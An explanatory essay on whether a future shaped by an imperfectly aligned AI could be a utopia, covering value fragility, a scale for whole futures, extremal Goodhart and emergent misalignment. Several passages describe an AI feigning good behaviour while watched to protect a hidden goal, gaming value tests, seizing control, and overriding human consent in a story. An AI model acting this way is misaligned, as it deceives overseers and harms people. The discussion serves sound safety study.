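# Would a good-enough future count as a utopia, and would suffering remain in it?

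## The question and the terms it needs

A utopia is an imagined society in which life goes extremely well for its members. Thomas More coined the word in 1516 from Greek roots meaning "no place", playing on its likeness to *eutopia*, "good place". Most writers on utopia ask what a perfect society would be like, or whether one could exist. A less familiar question is whether a future that is very good, but not as good as it could have been, would count as a utopia, and whether people in it would still suffer. Philosophers come to this question when they compare whole futures, and psychologists study part of it when they ask how people feel about improved circumstances.

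The question also comes up in work on AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems whose goals match what people want. Much of the daily work involves getting a system to do the task a user has set, but the wider worry is about systems powerful enough to shape the whole future. Such a system is imperfectly aligned if its goals are close to what people value, or would value on reflection, but not exactly the same. For example, an AI might give happiness and freedom about the weight people would give them but too little weight to variety, so that its world is pleasant, free and rather uniform. The definition includes "on reflection" because people disagree and change their minds, so an AI that copied today's opinions perfectly might still miss what the same people would come to endorse.

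In a fairly bad scenario, an AI gains power quickly, people correct its mistakes too slowly, and its slightly wrong values become permanent. This is lock-in, a state in which values or institutions are so entrenched that later generations cannot change them. One conjecture is that even then, the AI's values might be close enough to human values that people today would see the future it makes as a marvellous utopia. It would fall short only of a still better world that people might design after thousands of years of thought. The conjecture is only that this could well happen, depending on how large the errors are and how fast people can correct them.

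The idea of a good-enough future conflicts with value fragility, the claim that a small error in the values that steer the future would destroy most or all of the future's worth. The article *Complexity of value* illustrates this with an AI that has 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness. The AI may produce none of the value, rather than the 95 per cent one might have expected.

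One reply to the conjecture is that there will be suffering for as long as the world is short of the global optimum, the best of all available outcomes, and anyone realises it. The argument is that our ancestors would have thought a country with plentiful food, clean water and little disease was a utopia, yet the people who live in such countries want something better. A global optimum differs from a local optimum, which no small change improves although a better outcome exists elsewhere. A local optimum is like a minor summit, where a walker can only go down at first even if there is a higher mountain across the valley.

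The reply and the conjecture can both be true. A future could look like a utopia to us and still contain people who suffer because they know of something better. To understand the disagreement, we first need a way to say how good a future is and what we are comparing it with.

### A scale for whole futures

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) build such a scale from two fixed points. Extinction has the value 0. They define it as the human population falling to nothing with no morally valuable successor, so a world in which flourishing digital minds had replaced humanity would not count. A best feasible future has the value 1. This is a future as good as humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, which they set at the 99.99th percentile of possible futures. A well-informed person would think there was only a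 one in ten thousand chance of a better one.

A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90 per cent of the value of a best feasible future, and a mostly-great future has at least 50 per cent. A good-enough future is defined more loosely, as one that people today would call wonderful but that is not near-best. The future in the conjecture might be good-enough or near-best, because it is described only as falling short of the very best utopia.

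Fifty per cent of what, though? Nobody has a unit in which to measure the worth of a civilisation. Moorhouse and MacAskill get round this with gambles. Take some future and compare two prospects: that future for certain, or a lottery that yields a best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. If *p* is very close to 1, the lottery is the better prospect (unless the future on offer is itself about as good as a best feasible one). If *p* is very close to 0, the certain future is better, provided it beats extinction at all. Somewhere in between is a probability at which the two prospects are exactly equally good, and that probability is the value of the future. The arithmetic is

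*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a 50-50 gamble between a best feasible future and extinction. If the gamble is better than the future, that future is worth less than 0.5 and is not mostly-great. "Better" here means morally better, all things considered, regardless of how nervous someone would feel about the gamble.

The scale also runs below 0, since a world of widespread torment could be worse than no world at all. If a gamble with even odds of that world or a best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction, then that world is worth −1. The scale also runs a little above 1, because a best feasible future is a percentile. Some very unlikely outcomes may be better, and the best of these is the global optimum. Taken literally, then, the reply from our ancestors would imply suffering even in a society that had fully attained a best feasible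 future, as long as somebody noticed the gap between it and the global optimum.

Using the scale requires four assumptions about how a person ranks prospects, including lotteries. They must be able to say of any two prospects that one is better or that they are equally good. Their rankings must not be circular. If they think A is better than B, they must still think so after each is mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. And they must not consider any outcome so good or so bad that no probability, however small, could balance it, because then there might be no switching point *p*. These are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down for expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk. Some people think that certain futures can't be compared, and Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that the scale fails for them. Using the scale doesn't require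 consequentialism, the view that the right act is always the one with the best outcome. Someone can rank futures this way and still think it wrong to betray a friend to bring about the best one.

People in a future worth only 0.3 might still live better than anyone has ever lived. Crossing a threshold adds no extra value, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth exactly as much as a rise from 0.45 to 0.55, even though the second takes the future over the mostly-great line. Anyone who gives a peaceful and happy future the value 0.5 must also say that a 60 per cent chance of a best feasible future, with a 40 per cent chance of extinction, would be better than having that peaceful and happy future for sure. Some will accept this, while others will take it as a sign that 0.5 was too low.

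### Common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill use as a test case a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, about twelve times as many as now, and they can choose to live on Earth or elsewhere in the solar system. All of them are wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that does not harm others, and they can choose from a wide range of groups and cultures. Science and technology advance without putting the world at risk. People bargain instead of fighting wars, and the Earth has recovered from the damage they did to it. Animals suffer very little, and so do any artificial beings that can suffer.

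In the future described, people are free from *unnecessary* suffering and the suffering of other beings is *minimal*, so some suffering could remain. Both words are open to argument. Grief may be necessary if the only way to abolish it is to stop people from loving anyone. Whether a painful failure is necessary depends on how much we value the freedom to attempt difficult things.

The description also does not determine where this society falls on the scale. In a worked illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill assign common-sense utopia a value of 0.8 on moral views that set an upper limit to how good a future can be, and 0.0001 on a view without a limit. They chose these figures to show how far moral views can diverge, and did not measure or derive them. Two people could agree on every fact about this society, yet one could think it close to the best future humanity might have had while the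 other thought humanity had lost nearly all the value it could have had.

### Recognition, share and suffering

The conjecture and the reply mix three questions. Would people recognise the future as a utopia? What share of the possible value would it hold? Would it contain suffering?

A medieval farmer, a person today and an inhabitant of the future in question might disagree about whether to recognize that future as a utopia. In the conjecture, the judges are people today.

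Share compares a future with what could have happened instead, so it can't be determined by examining the future alone, and it can change even while every life stays the same. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that around the 1920s, cosmologists began to appreciate that the part of the universe humanity could affect was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. On the view that value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, this discovery shrank the share held by any society that stays in one solar system by the same factor, but it may have changed very little if value levels off once a society is large and happy enough.

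Suffering, by contrast, depends on what the inhabitants of a future feel, so we can ask about it without knowing what a best feasible future would be like.

A few cases show that these questions can have different answers. Most people today would probably call a single small planet of blissful people a utopia, and if none of them were ever in pain or distress, it would contain no suffering. Yet it may achieve only a tiny share of the value of a best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies within humanity's eventual reach. If value grows in proportion to resources, and nobody would otherwise have put the other galaxies to very good use, then even an ideal society that filled the whole Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of that value, and one planet would achieve far less.

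A civilisation could also span all those galaxies, with superb art and deep friendships, and have laws that let people refuse help. A few lives in every million include long stretches of misery that others could have relieved. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention respect for autonomy as one reason a future society might let some suffering persist. This civilisation could still be near-best if a unit of suffering merely cancels a unit of happiness, but its share could be far lower if suffering should weigh extremely heavily. Whether a future contains suffering is therefore a separate question from how large its share is, but on some moral views the answer to one largely settles the other.

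A future could also be highly valuable without people today recognising it as a utopia. Suppose that only pleasant experience makes a life go well, and that a future society fills the reachable universe with simple minds that feel constant bliss but know nothing and love nobody. On that theory, the society may have come close to a best feasible future, and nothing in it suffers, but many people today would be dismayed by it. Conversely, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people could engineer their own preferences, and those of their children, to be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances. Such people would call their society a utopia, though few people from our time would agree.

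Compared with these cases, the conjecture covers less than it first appears to. It is that the future would meet the test of recognition, but that its share would be below that of the very best utopia by some unstated amount. It doesn't cover suffering. The reply is a claim about suffering, with the point about recognition accepted at least for the sake of argument. Neither includes an estimate of the share, which is what value fragility would reduce. Someone could therefore accept both and still not know whether the future had kept 90 per cent of what was possible or a millionth.

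### Two kinds of suffering

The reply must also distinguish two kinds of suffering. Remaining suffering is suffering that a future still contains although it could have been prevented. Suffering from comparison is distress at knowing that something better is possible. A patient has remaining suffering if doctors could cure her illness but nobody told them about it. She may not suffer from comparison if she believes that nothing can be done. A healthy, comfortable man suffers from comparison if he lies awake over the better world his society failed to build.

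Remaining suffering and suffering from comparison can overlap. If a society could have spared the man his distress, by changing his mind or by keeping the knowledge from him, then his distress is remaining suffering too, though many people would think either remedy worse than the distress. Some suffering is of neither kind, such as unpreventable grief that involves no thought of a better world. People can also want something better without suffering from comparison. An engineer who knows that her bridge could be lighter may enjoy working on the next one.

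Taken literally, the reply is about suffering from comparison, since it makes the suffering depend on somebody realising that the world falls short. According to the reply, it is enough for suffering that a better outcome is available and someone knows it. If nobody knows, the reply implies nothing about whether there is suffering, even in a world full of curable disease. Nor does it imply that a world at the global optimum would be free of suffering, because the best available outcome might contain some.

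The reply also doesn't specify how much suffering would remain, because it needs only one person who realises. In a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion people, it would be true whether one person was unhappy or the whole population was deeply regretful, but the second world would contain far more suffering.

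## Whether a small error in an AI's values would cost a little or nearly everything

If value is fragile, the conjecture is doubtful, because a future made by an AI with slightly wrong values might not look like a utopia to people today. The best-known statement of the claim that value is fragile is *Value is Fragile* (2009), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals and "metamorals" reliably and in detail. Metamorals are roughly the standards by which people criticise and revise their morals.

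Yudkowsky thinks a successful future need not look human. It could be a galaxy of strange beings who trade goods we can't imagine and live lives we could never understand. If the future doesn't inherit human values, he expects it to be dull. His stock example is a universe full of paperclips, made by a system whose only goal is to make as many as possible.

### One value missing

Yudkowsky's other examples are more relevant to small errors than the paperclip maximiser, whose values are nowhere near human ones. In one, a mind shares almost all human values but doesn't mind repetition. It might find the single best experience there is and replay it until the end of time, across all the space it can reach.

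In another example, the mind knows which feelings people most enjoy but not that those feelings should be about something real. It feels that it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. In the last example, a system makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such a system is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

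Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks there is more than one value whose loss would be enough to leave the future almost worthless, but he doesn't claim that every error would do this. *In Praise of Boredom* picks out sympathy, boredom and consciousness, though it calls any such short list a fool's errand. He thinks that losing one of the three would remove most of the future's expected value, but that an alien species that had evolved just these few things might be one we would want as friends. This is a milder position than the slogan "value is fragile" suggests. If aliens with only a few of our values could be good company, an AI's values could differ from ours in many ways without ruining the future, as long as the few essential ones were intact.

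Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent system might not stop repeating itself pointlessly, because it has made no mistake by its own standards. It works out correctly which actions serve its goals, and nothing in those goals counts against repetition. Any mind has a reason to try new things, since it would otherwise miss better options, but it can do so without feeling boredom or liking novelty for its own sake. For example, a diner might try every restaurant in town, find the best one and eat the same dish there for the rest of her life. Yudkowsky expects most possible maximisers to behave this way.

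Some have objected that competition would preserve boredom, because rivals keep changing the environment and a mind that stops learning falls behind. Competition may well preserve exploration, but that is no reason to expect minds to keep enjoying it, and an AI that had locked in its values would have no rivals to keep up with.

If an AI doesn't care about some good, it takes a further argument to show that there will be almost none of it. The usual argument is about resources. Even a world that people would find merely decent takes matter, energy and space, which an AI can nearly always use for something else. If the AI gives a good no weight, it will see any resources used on that good as wasted. So the good survives only where it takes no resources or happens to serve some other goal.

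### A failed utopia that some readers wanted

A short story about an AI that almost gets things right shows a gentler kind of failure. Its programmer wants people to be happy and gives it 107 precautions, including never to lie or tamper with anyone's mind. Over about three hours, the AI becomes immensely powerful. It concludes that men and women can't make each other as happy as purpose-made companions could, so it moves all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and creates partners for both groups. It also reverses ageing, heals injuries and stops lethal violence.

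Nobody agreed to any of this, and marriages end overnight. The AI can predict every objection, but heeding objections is not on the list. Soon 90 per cent of humanity wants the AI dead, which triggers one of the precautions and makes it vanish, but the world it made stays as it is.

Some readers said they would choose the story's world over ours. One thought an end to disease and ageing was well worth a few decades of separation between families, and another would have pressed a button to create this world. Other readers liked it much less. The story never makes clear what happened to children or to people who aren't heterosexual, and the hero doesn't miss a single female friend or colleague. Anyone who finds the bargain attractive has to guess what the story leaves out, and probably guesses favourably.

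The AI in the story lacks respect for consent as completely as the mind in Yudkowsky's example lacks boredom, but the result is far from an empty universe. Because of the precaution against tampering with minds, people kept their loves, grudges and curiosity, and they can rebuild a good deal. The harm from a missing value seems to depend on which other values are still in place.

The reader who would have pressed the button thought that many failed utopias would be pretty great, but that we had very little chance of reaching one by accident. This worry is different from value fragility, because someone can believe that small errors would do little harm and still expect disaster if they think our errors will be large.

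### Learning values instead of writing them down

In his essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants a critic's point that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways of being "slightly" wrong. Each resembles a written definition of a good future with a line missing. But today's AI systems learn from enormous numbers of examples rather than from written definitions, and what they learn will arguably be wrong in a less damaging way.

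A person describing a face in words could easily forget to mention the nostrils, and an artist who followed the description exactly would draw something horrible. A system that has learned from many photographs of faces is unlikely to leave the nostrils out. It might get the jaw or the hairline a bit wrong, but most people would accept the result as a face. If an AI learns values in the same way, its errors will be more like slight inaccuracies across all its values than the complete absence of one, such as boredom.

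The main reply is that "slightly wrong" needs a measure of distance, and nobody knows how to specify the right one. Two things that people consider similar may be far apart in a system's representation of the world, and vice versa. A system that has learned only from recordings might represent a happy man and a flawless simulation of him that feels nothing as almost the same, though for us they might be as far apart as two things can be. On this view, value might be quite robust to errors that people would call small, but very fragile to errors that are small by the system's measure.

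Defenders of learned values answer that machine learning is good at learning measures of distance. Simple hand-written rules for recognising objects or speech were fragile too, and learned ones handle those tasks well. Sceptics agree that learned systems predict well but doubt that the systems use our concepts to do it. They point to adversarial examples, images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a system mistake one object for another. The defenders suspect that these errors come from the data. A system that could also touch things, hear them and see what happens when it acts might form a concept of a tree very like ours.

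The two sides are partly answering different questions. The defenders are predicting what will probably happen, while the sceptics are asking what anyone could verify in advance. An engineer designing the longest bridge ever built won't go ahead merely because shorter bridges of the same type have stood. She wants a model of this particular bridge, because extrapolation is most likely to fail in the record-breaking case. But a bridge that nobody checked may still stand. Likewise, we can't verify an AI's values, which is a good reason for caution but only weak evidence that the values are badly wrong.

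Human behaviour also leaves many moral questions open. A system that learns from millions of examples of people being kind, keeping promises and looking after their children could still conclude either that creating a new happy person makes the world better or that only making existing people happy does. It could also go either way on whether enough tiny annoyances can outweigh one person's torture. People disagree about both questions, and everyday conduct hardly bears on either, so the system's answers will depend on assumptions that the examples don't contain, and any answer could look catastrophic to somebody.

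The argument from faces also depends on training continuing to pull the system towards the target. A system might instead learn some other goal, realise that its trainers are watching, and behave well so that they leave the goal alone. Training would no longer correct the goal, because the behaviour would already look right. With nothing keeping the goal near human values, there would be no reason to expect it to be only slightly off. A deceptive system therefore doesn't count as imperfectly aligned under the conjecture, and the case for learned values covers only systems that are honestly trying but somewhat mistaken.

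### When a close approximation is good enough

In one situation, we can prove that small errors lead to only small losses. Suppose an AI rates every possible future on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, and no rating is off by more than ε. The AI then brings about the future it rates highest. At worst, it underrates the best future by ε and overrates the one it picks by ε, so the one it picks falls short of the best by at most 2ε.

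For example, suppose ε is 0.05. The AI might rate the best future, worth 1, at 0.95, and also give 0.95 to a future worth 0.90. It may then pick the second. It would rate anything worth less than 0.90 below the best future, so it wouldn't choose it. An AI that is never wrong by more than 0.05 will therefore always deliver a near-best future, and one that is never wrong by more than 0.25 will always deliver a mostly-great one.

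An AI whose ratings of possible futures are accurate on average could still choose a worthless one. If the best future is worth 1, an AI might rate a billion futures perfectly but give 1.1 to one that is worth nothing. Its average error would be tiny, but it would choose the worthless future every time because it picks the highest rating. A learned model of values will probably be most accurate about situations like those it learned from. A powerful AI could create situations that nobody has ever been in, where its ratings might be badly wrong.

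Carlsmith gives the most general version of this argument, called extremal Goodhart after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Within a limited range of options, a slightly wrong goal may be closely correlated with the right one. A system that optimises very hard searches a far larger range, and somewhere in that range the correlation fails. We then can't tell how well a future scores on the right goal from the fact that it scores as high as possible on the wrong one. We should expect it to be about as good as a future picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing.

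Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, since it still needs an explanation of when and why the two goals diverge. That they diverge *completely* is also a strong claim. Researchers have seen something similar in image recognition. When they searched for the picture that would most strongly activate part of a network, they often got noisy patterns that don't resemble anything in particular. But those networks had learned only to label pictures, and it isn't clear how far the result applies to systems that have learned much more about the world.

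### Steep and gentle directions

A toy model makes the talk of distance more precise. Picture all possible worlds as a landscape whose height is their value, with the best world at the top of a smooth hill. If we move a distance *e* from the top in some direction, the value we lose is approximately

loss = ½ × *k* × *e*².

Here *k* is the curvature, which measures how sharply the hill falls away in that direction. When *k* is 0.01, a move of 1 lowers the value by 0.005. When *k* is 10, the same move lowers it by 5, a thousand times as much. The units are arbitrary and the figures are useful only for comparison, since a loss of 5 on the scale for whole futures would mean a world much worse than extinction.

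If we accept a loss of 0.1, we can be off by about 4.5 in the gentle direction but only 0.14 in the steep one. In this model, then, value is robust if the worlds an AI can reach differ from the best one only in gentle directions, such as the style of the buildings, and fragile if they also differ in steep ones, such as whether the inhabitants are free.

The model measures errors in the world, but our question is about errors in the AI's values, which can behave quite differently. An AI might have exactly our values plus a slight extra taste for something, which pulls it in one direction with strength *g*. It will move until going further would lose as much as it gains, at a distance of *g*/*k*. The loss is then *g*²/2*k*. With a pull of 0.1, the AI drifts 10 in the gentle direction and loses 0.5, while in the steep direction it drifts 0.01 and loses 0.0005.

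Unlike in the earlier pattern, the steep directions, where we care strongly about what happens, are now the safe ones. If an AI also cares strongly about those things, a minor quirk in its values won't push it far from them. It will indulge the quirk where we hardly mind. This supports the conjecture as long as the AI has the steepness right. If it treats freedom as a gentle direction when for us it is a steep one, the quirk can lead it to give us far less freedom than we want.

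The smooth-hill model also leaves out the cases that frighten Yudkowsky most, such as a universe that replays one experience forever, because it describes only worlds near the top. Describing those cases requires a model in which the AI's values omit something altogether.

### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a model in which a person values several features of the world but gives an AI a reward that depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature can mean less of another. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any incomplete goal indefinitely will drive the person's overall utility below any given level.

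A made-up example with two goods shows how this can happen. There are 10 units of resources to divide between comfort and variety. The true value of the world is the natural logarithm of comfort plus the natural logarithm of variety, so halving either good lowers this value by about 0.69, however little of that good is left. The AI's reward counts only comfort.

At first, 2 units go to comfort, 5 go to variety and 3 are unused, which gives a value of 2.30. The AI puts the unused units into comfort, which raises the value to its maximum of 3.22, and everyone is pleased. But the AI counts only comfort, so it starts moving resources from variety to comfort. With 9 units of comfort and 1 of variety, the value is down to 2.20. With 9.99 and 0.01, it is −2.30, and because the AI can always halve the variety again, the value can fall without limit.

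Two small changes to the example make the outcome far less bleak. Suppose first that the AI gives variety too little weight instead of none. If it gives variety half the proper weight, it settles on about 6.7 units of comfort and 3.3 of variety, for a value of 3.10, only 0.12 below the best. If it gives variety a tenth of the proper weight, the value falls to 2.11, which is a serious loss. In this example, the damage is limited even if the AI severely underweights variety, and becomes unlimited only if it ignores variety completely. The argument from learned faces in effect depends on AI systems underweighting things and seldom omitting them.

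The other change is to people's values. Let the value of the world be the sum of square roots instead of logarithms, and let the AI ignore variety as before. It ends up with 10 units of comfort and no variety at all, for a value of 3.16. The best possible is 4.47, so the world keeps 71 per cent of what it could have had. Here variety is a welcome extra that comfort can partly replace. With logarithms it was more like air. (If the goods multiplied instead, then losing any one of them would take the total to zero.)

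The theorem therefore shows what follows under certain conditions, but not whether human values meet them. According to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the person can get a better result if the reward can refer to the full state of the world, or if she can update the goal over time. Updating helps only while people can still correct the AI, which lock-in would prevent.

### How hard the AI pushes

All these failures involve a system that pushes its goal to the limit. Value fragility is a claim about how sensitive the outcome is to the values of whoever is in charge, given a starting point and a process that shapes the future. With a different process, the same error in values may do more or less harm. People who expect one AI to take over and maximise something often talk past people who expect many limited systems under human supervision, even when they agree about how far off the AI's values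 are.

Suppose the AI with a billion correct ratings and one terrible mistake chooses at random from the top 1 per cent of futures instead of taking the highest-rated one. This is a simple version of what researchers call a quantilizer. The top 1 per cent contains about ten million futures, so the AI's chance of picking the worthless one is about one in ten million, but it gives up the very best options. The method helps much less if overrated futures are common near the top, and nobody has shown that a powerful AI would keep choosing this way.

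The outcome also depends on how easily the AI's goals can be satisfied. Some goals are easy to satisfy, such as making at least one paperclip. An AI might get 99 per cent of what it wants from a few star systems and need all the other galaxies only for the last 1 per cent. If it also cared a little about how things went by our standards, it could leave nearly everything to us and still get almost all of what it wants. So a little kindness in an AI might do as much good as very accurate values, provided its idea of what we want is roughly right.

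It is less obvious that sharing power among several AIs would help. If one fills its region with paperclips and another fills its own with staples, we are no better off than if a single AI had filled everything with paperclips. It is hard to find an account of why a mixed world would be good by the standards of somebody with no share of the power, though people often feel that it would be healthier, perhaps because its members would have to bargain and adapt to each other.

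Value fragility would also affect how AIs behave towards us. If futures shaped by slightly different values are worthless by our standards, then an AI with slightly different values should find our ideal future worthless by its own. It would have more to gain from trying to seize control, even at poor odds, than an AI that thought our future was nearly as good as its own.

### Whether people pass the same test

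Humans also differ from each other in their values. Carlsmith asks why the extremal Goodhart argument should apply to an AI whose values are slightly off but not to a human whose values are slightly off too. He has friends who would be happy with a universe of repeated bliss, or wonderful experiences inside a machine. By Yudkowsky's standards, these friends would empty the future of value if they were in charge of it.

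People also tend to agree about ordinary cases and disagree about extreme ones. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would tell you to comfort a sick friend. But with unlimited power, a classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian might prefer a universe with nobody in it. Carlsmith follows this reasoning to the conclusion that each person can trust nobody but herself with such power, and perhaps not even herself next year, since reading a few more books or falling in love could have changed her values.

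Carlsmith doesn't believe this conclusion. He thinks a great many humans would do far better than paperclips, and he treats the argument's momentum as a reason to look harder at its premises. One possible reply is that people's values would converge if they thought for long enough. This is different from denying that value is fragile. People might converge on exactly the same values even though a small error in those values would ruin the future, or they might end up with different values and still find each other's futures delightful. Carlsmith calls convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended properly, and points out that human values, like an AI's, are tangled and could be sorted out in many ways.

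The comparison counts against the strongest version of value fragility. Most of us don't think a future guided by a thoughtful stranger would be worthless, even though her values certainly differ from ours. If we're right, some differences in values wouldn't ruin the future, even under heavy optimisation. But an AI's differences from us might not be of that kind. The stranger can get bored and feel pain, and she grew up among people who did or didn't love her, while an AI may share none of this with us.

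### What current models suggest

Language models have learned much of what people say about a good life without anyone defining it. A model asked to describe an ideal society will probably mention friendship, freedom and novelty, so the old scenario in which a programmer forgets to include boredom in an AI's values doesn't fit them well. But Yudkowsky's argument was always about what a system aims at, and a system could describe human values perfectly and still aim at something else.

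Experiments on emergent misalignment bear more directly on small errors, and they show that a narrow fault can spread widely. In 2025 researchers further trained a language model to write code with security holes without warning the user. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or the future of humanity. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans.

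This result counts against the hope that errors will be mild and local. A developer who checked only the model's code would not have noticed the other changes. But in a variant of the experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security, and the wider bad behaviour mostly did not appear. The model seems to have picked up something like ill intent from the first set of examples, which was missing from the second. Researchers later found that training on a few hundred examples of good answers could restore such a model's good behaviour.

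These results suggest that a model's conduct in one area is linked to its conduct in others, which could support either side. If so, one bad lesson can do widespread harm, though a modest amount of good training could also do widespread good. A model that has learned to care about people in some respects may be unlikely to leave out one human value and keep all the rest. But the experiments looked at what models say and do in short exchanges. None of them gave a model the power to reshape a world, which is where a slightly wrong goal would lead to different results from the right one.

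### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement could be tested by experiment. Researchers could train one system to judge how good a described society is, have another search for the descriptions it rates highest, and give people plenty of time to look for flaws in them. They could then measure how people's own ratings change as the second system searches harder. If those ratings kept rising, the learned values would have held up over that range. If they rose and then fell, as in the example of comfort and variety, the turning point would show roughly how far those values can be optimised before the results get worse. However, people would be judging a page of text rather than an actual civilisation, and a system that searches for high ratings may simply find descriptions that mislead them.

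Another test would show whether a system's values omit a good or just give it too little weight. Researchers could offer the system a series of trades in which a society gives up more and more of one good, say variety or contact with reality, in return for more comfort. If the system requires more comfort for each further loss as the good runs out, it at least treats the good as something people can't do without. If it requires the same amount until none of the good is left, it treats the good as something comfort can replace. If it requires no comfort at all, its values omit the good, which is the kind of gap Yudkowsky described. Here too, a deceptive system could give the answers its examiners hoped for.

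Experiments on machines cannot show whether a particular good is indispensable to a good future. Suppose everyone agreed that an AI would create a universe of conscious beings who were free of pain and had one superb experience over and over. Yudkowsky would say that this future had lost nearly everything, while some of Carlsmith's friends would say that it had gone very well, because they disagree about what makes a future good.

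## The view that abundance and freedom are enough

Some people think it doesn't much matter which lives future people choose, as long as they are rich and free enough to live the lives they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this easygoing liberalism. On this view, common-sense utopia is at least a mostly-great future.

Someone who holds this view can think today's world is badly flawed and still expect greater wealth and knowledge to remove most of the flaws, without anyone aiming at an ideal society. Conservative and religious critics may disagree, because more technology could keep eroding the virtuous or spiritual ways of life they value most.

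Easygoing liberalism also requires less of an AI. Even if an AI undervalues variety, people who want it can create it themselves, as long as the AI supplies resources and otherwise leaves them alone. The AI must understand and care about consent, unlike the AI in the story of the failed utopia, but it doesn't need to know what makes music good.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a future of abundance in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He thinks powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. In his optimistic scenario, doctors can prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases and most cancers, people live about twice as long, and poor countries grow rich quickly. He is less confident about peace and democracy, which he doesn't expect AI to bring about by itself.

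Almost every moral outlook favours curing a child's cancer, so people who disagree about the ideal society could still welcome most of what Amodei describes. But he mainly describes the first decade or so after powerful AI arrives. We could be delighted with that decade and still not know how much of the possible value we would achieve over the next million years. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei turned to the dangers on the way, such as AI systems that escape human control and governments that use AI to seize power.

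### Many utopias instead of one

Healthy and wealthy people would still have to decide how to live together. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that different groups should live in different ways. He imagines that anyone can create a world by thinking of it, but that the people in it are equally free to leave for worlds of their own. Most of these worlds would soon empty, because nobody would stay in one as a slave, for example, if they could imagine a better one and move there. A world would last only if its members couldn't think of another that they would prefer and whose people would accept them.

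Real people can't do this, so Nozick proposes the nearest practical equivalent, a framework in which they can found, join and leave communities. A community may be as strict as its members like, for example by abolishing private property or requiring daily prayer, but it may not force outsiders to join. A minimal state oversees the communities, and its only role is to protect people from force, theft and fraud and to enforce their agreements.

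Nozick thinks people differ too much for one community to suit them all. His examples include the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, the actress Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra. He also doubts that anyone could design even one ideal community in advance. He would rather let people try many communities and leave those that don't work.

Ramsahoye (2026) writes in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* that Nozick's framework is arguably the closest thing to a consensus among writers on AI alignment and effective altruism about what a good future with advanced AI would look like. But he also describes how it could fail. One aggressive culture might spread through communities that are too open to outside influence until they are all alike, while communities that are too closed might trap their members, and a state could use AI to produce people who never want to leave. Even if every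 closed community were good and everyone already lived in the one they preferred, Ramsahoye would call the result only moderately good, because nobody could move later.

An easygoing liberal can't define freedom simply as getting what one wants, because citizens designed by a state to want what it provides also get what they want. She could add that people must form their desires without manipulation and be able to act on a change of mind. The framework is harder to extend to those who can't use a right to leave for another community, such as toddlers or digital minds whose owners can switch them off.

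### What refusing a gamble implies

We can gauge how highly people rate common-sense utopia, on a scale for whole futures where extinction is worth 0 and a best feasible future is worth 1, by considering which gambles they would refuse. Suppose we could trade a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction. Most people would probably refuse. This is a guess about intuitions, not a survey result, but Moorhouse and MacAskill feel this intuition too, although their conclusion implies that we should prefer such a gamble to many futures that seem wonderful.

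For anyone who reasons by expected value, refusing sets a minimum on the value of common-sense utopia. Let *V* be that value and *P* the value of the prize. The gamble is then worth

0.6 × *P* + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6*P*.

Someone who thinks the gamble is worse than the guaranteed utopia must think *V* is greater than 0.6*P*. If the prize only just counts as near-best, *P* is 0.9 and *V* must be above 0.54. If the prize is a best feasible future, *P* is 1 and *V* must be above 0.6.

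Either way, she has to regard common-sense utopia as mostly-great, because both figures are above 0.5. She has to regard it as near-best only if she would also turn down a gamble with an 85 per cent chance of a best feasible future and a 15 per cent chance of extinction. Some people who find the 60–40 gamble reckless might hesitate to turn this one down.

In its newsletter, Forethought considers a gamble with much worse odds, a 10 per cent chance of a best-case future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. Its writers report that their intuitions strongly favour common-sense utopia over this gamble. But refusing the gamble only implies that common-sense utopia is worth more than a tenth as much as the best-case future, so someone could refuse and still think that this society had lost almost 90 per cent of the value it could have had.

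People may also refuse for reasons unrelated to how good common-sense utopia is. If extinction comes soon, everyone now alive dies, and it may seem wrong to stake their lives on a better future for others. Forethought's version removes much of this worry by placing extinction a few hundred years away. Others may dislike risk itself. Suppose someone treats a 60 per cent chance of a best feasible future as worth only 0.36, the square of 0.6. She would refuse the gamble even if she thought common-sense utopia was worth 0.4. (She would need some other way to arrive at the 0.4, because the scale assumes that people don't discount chances like this.)

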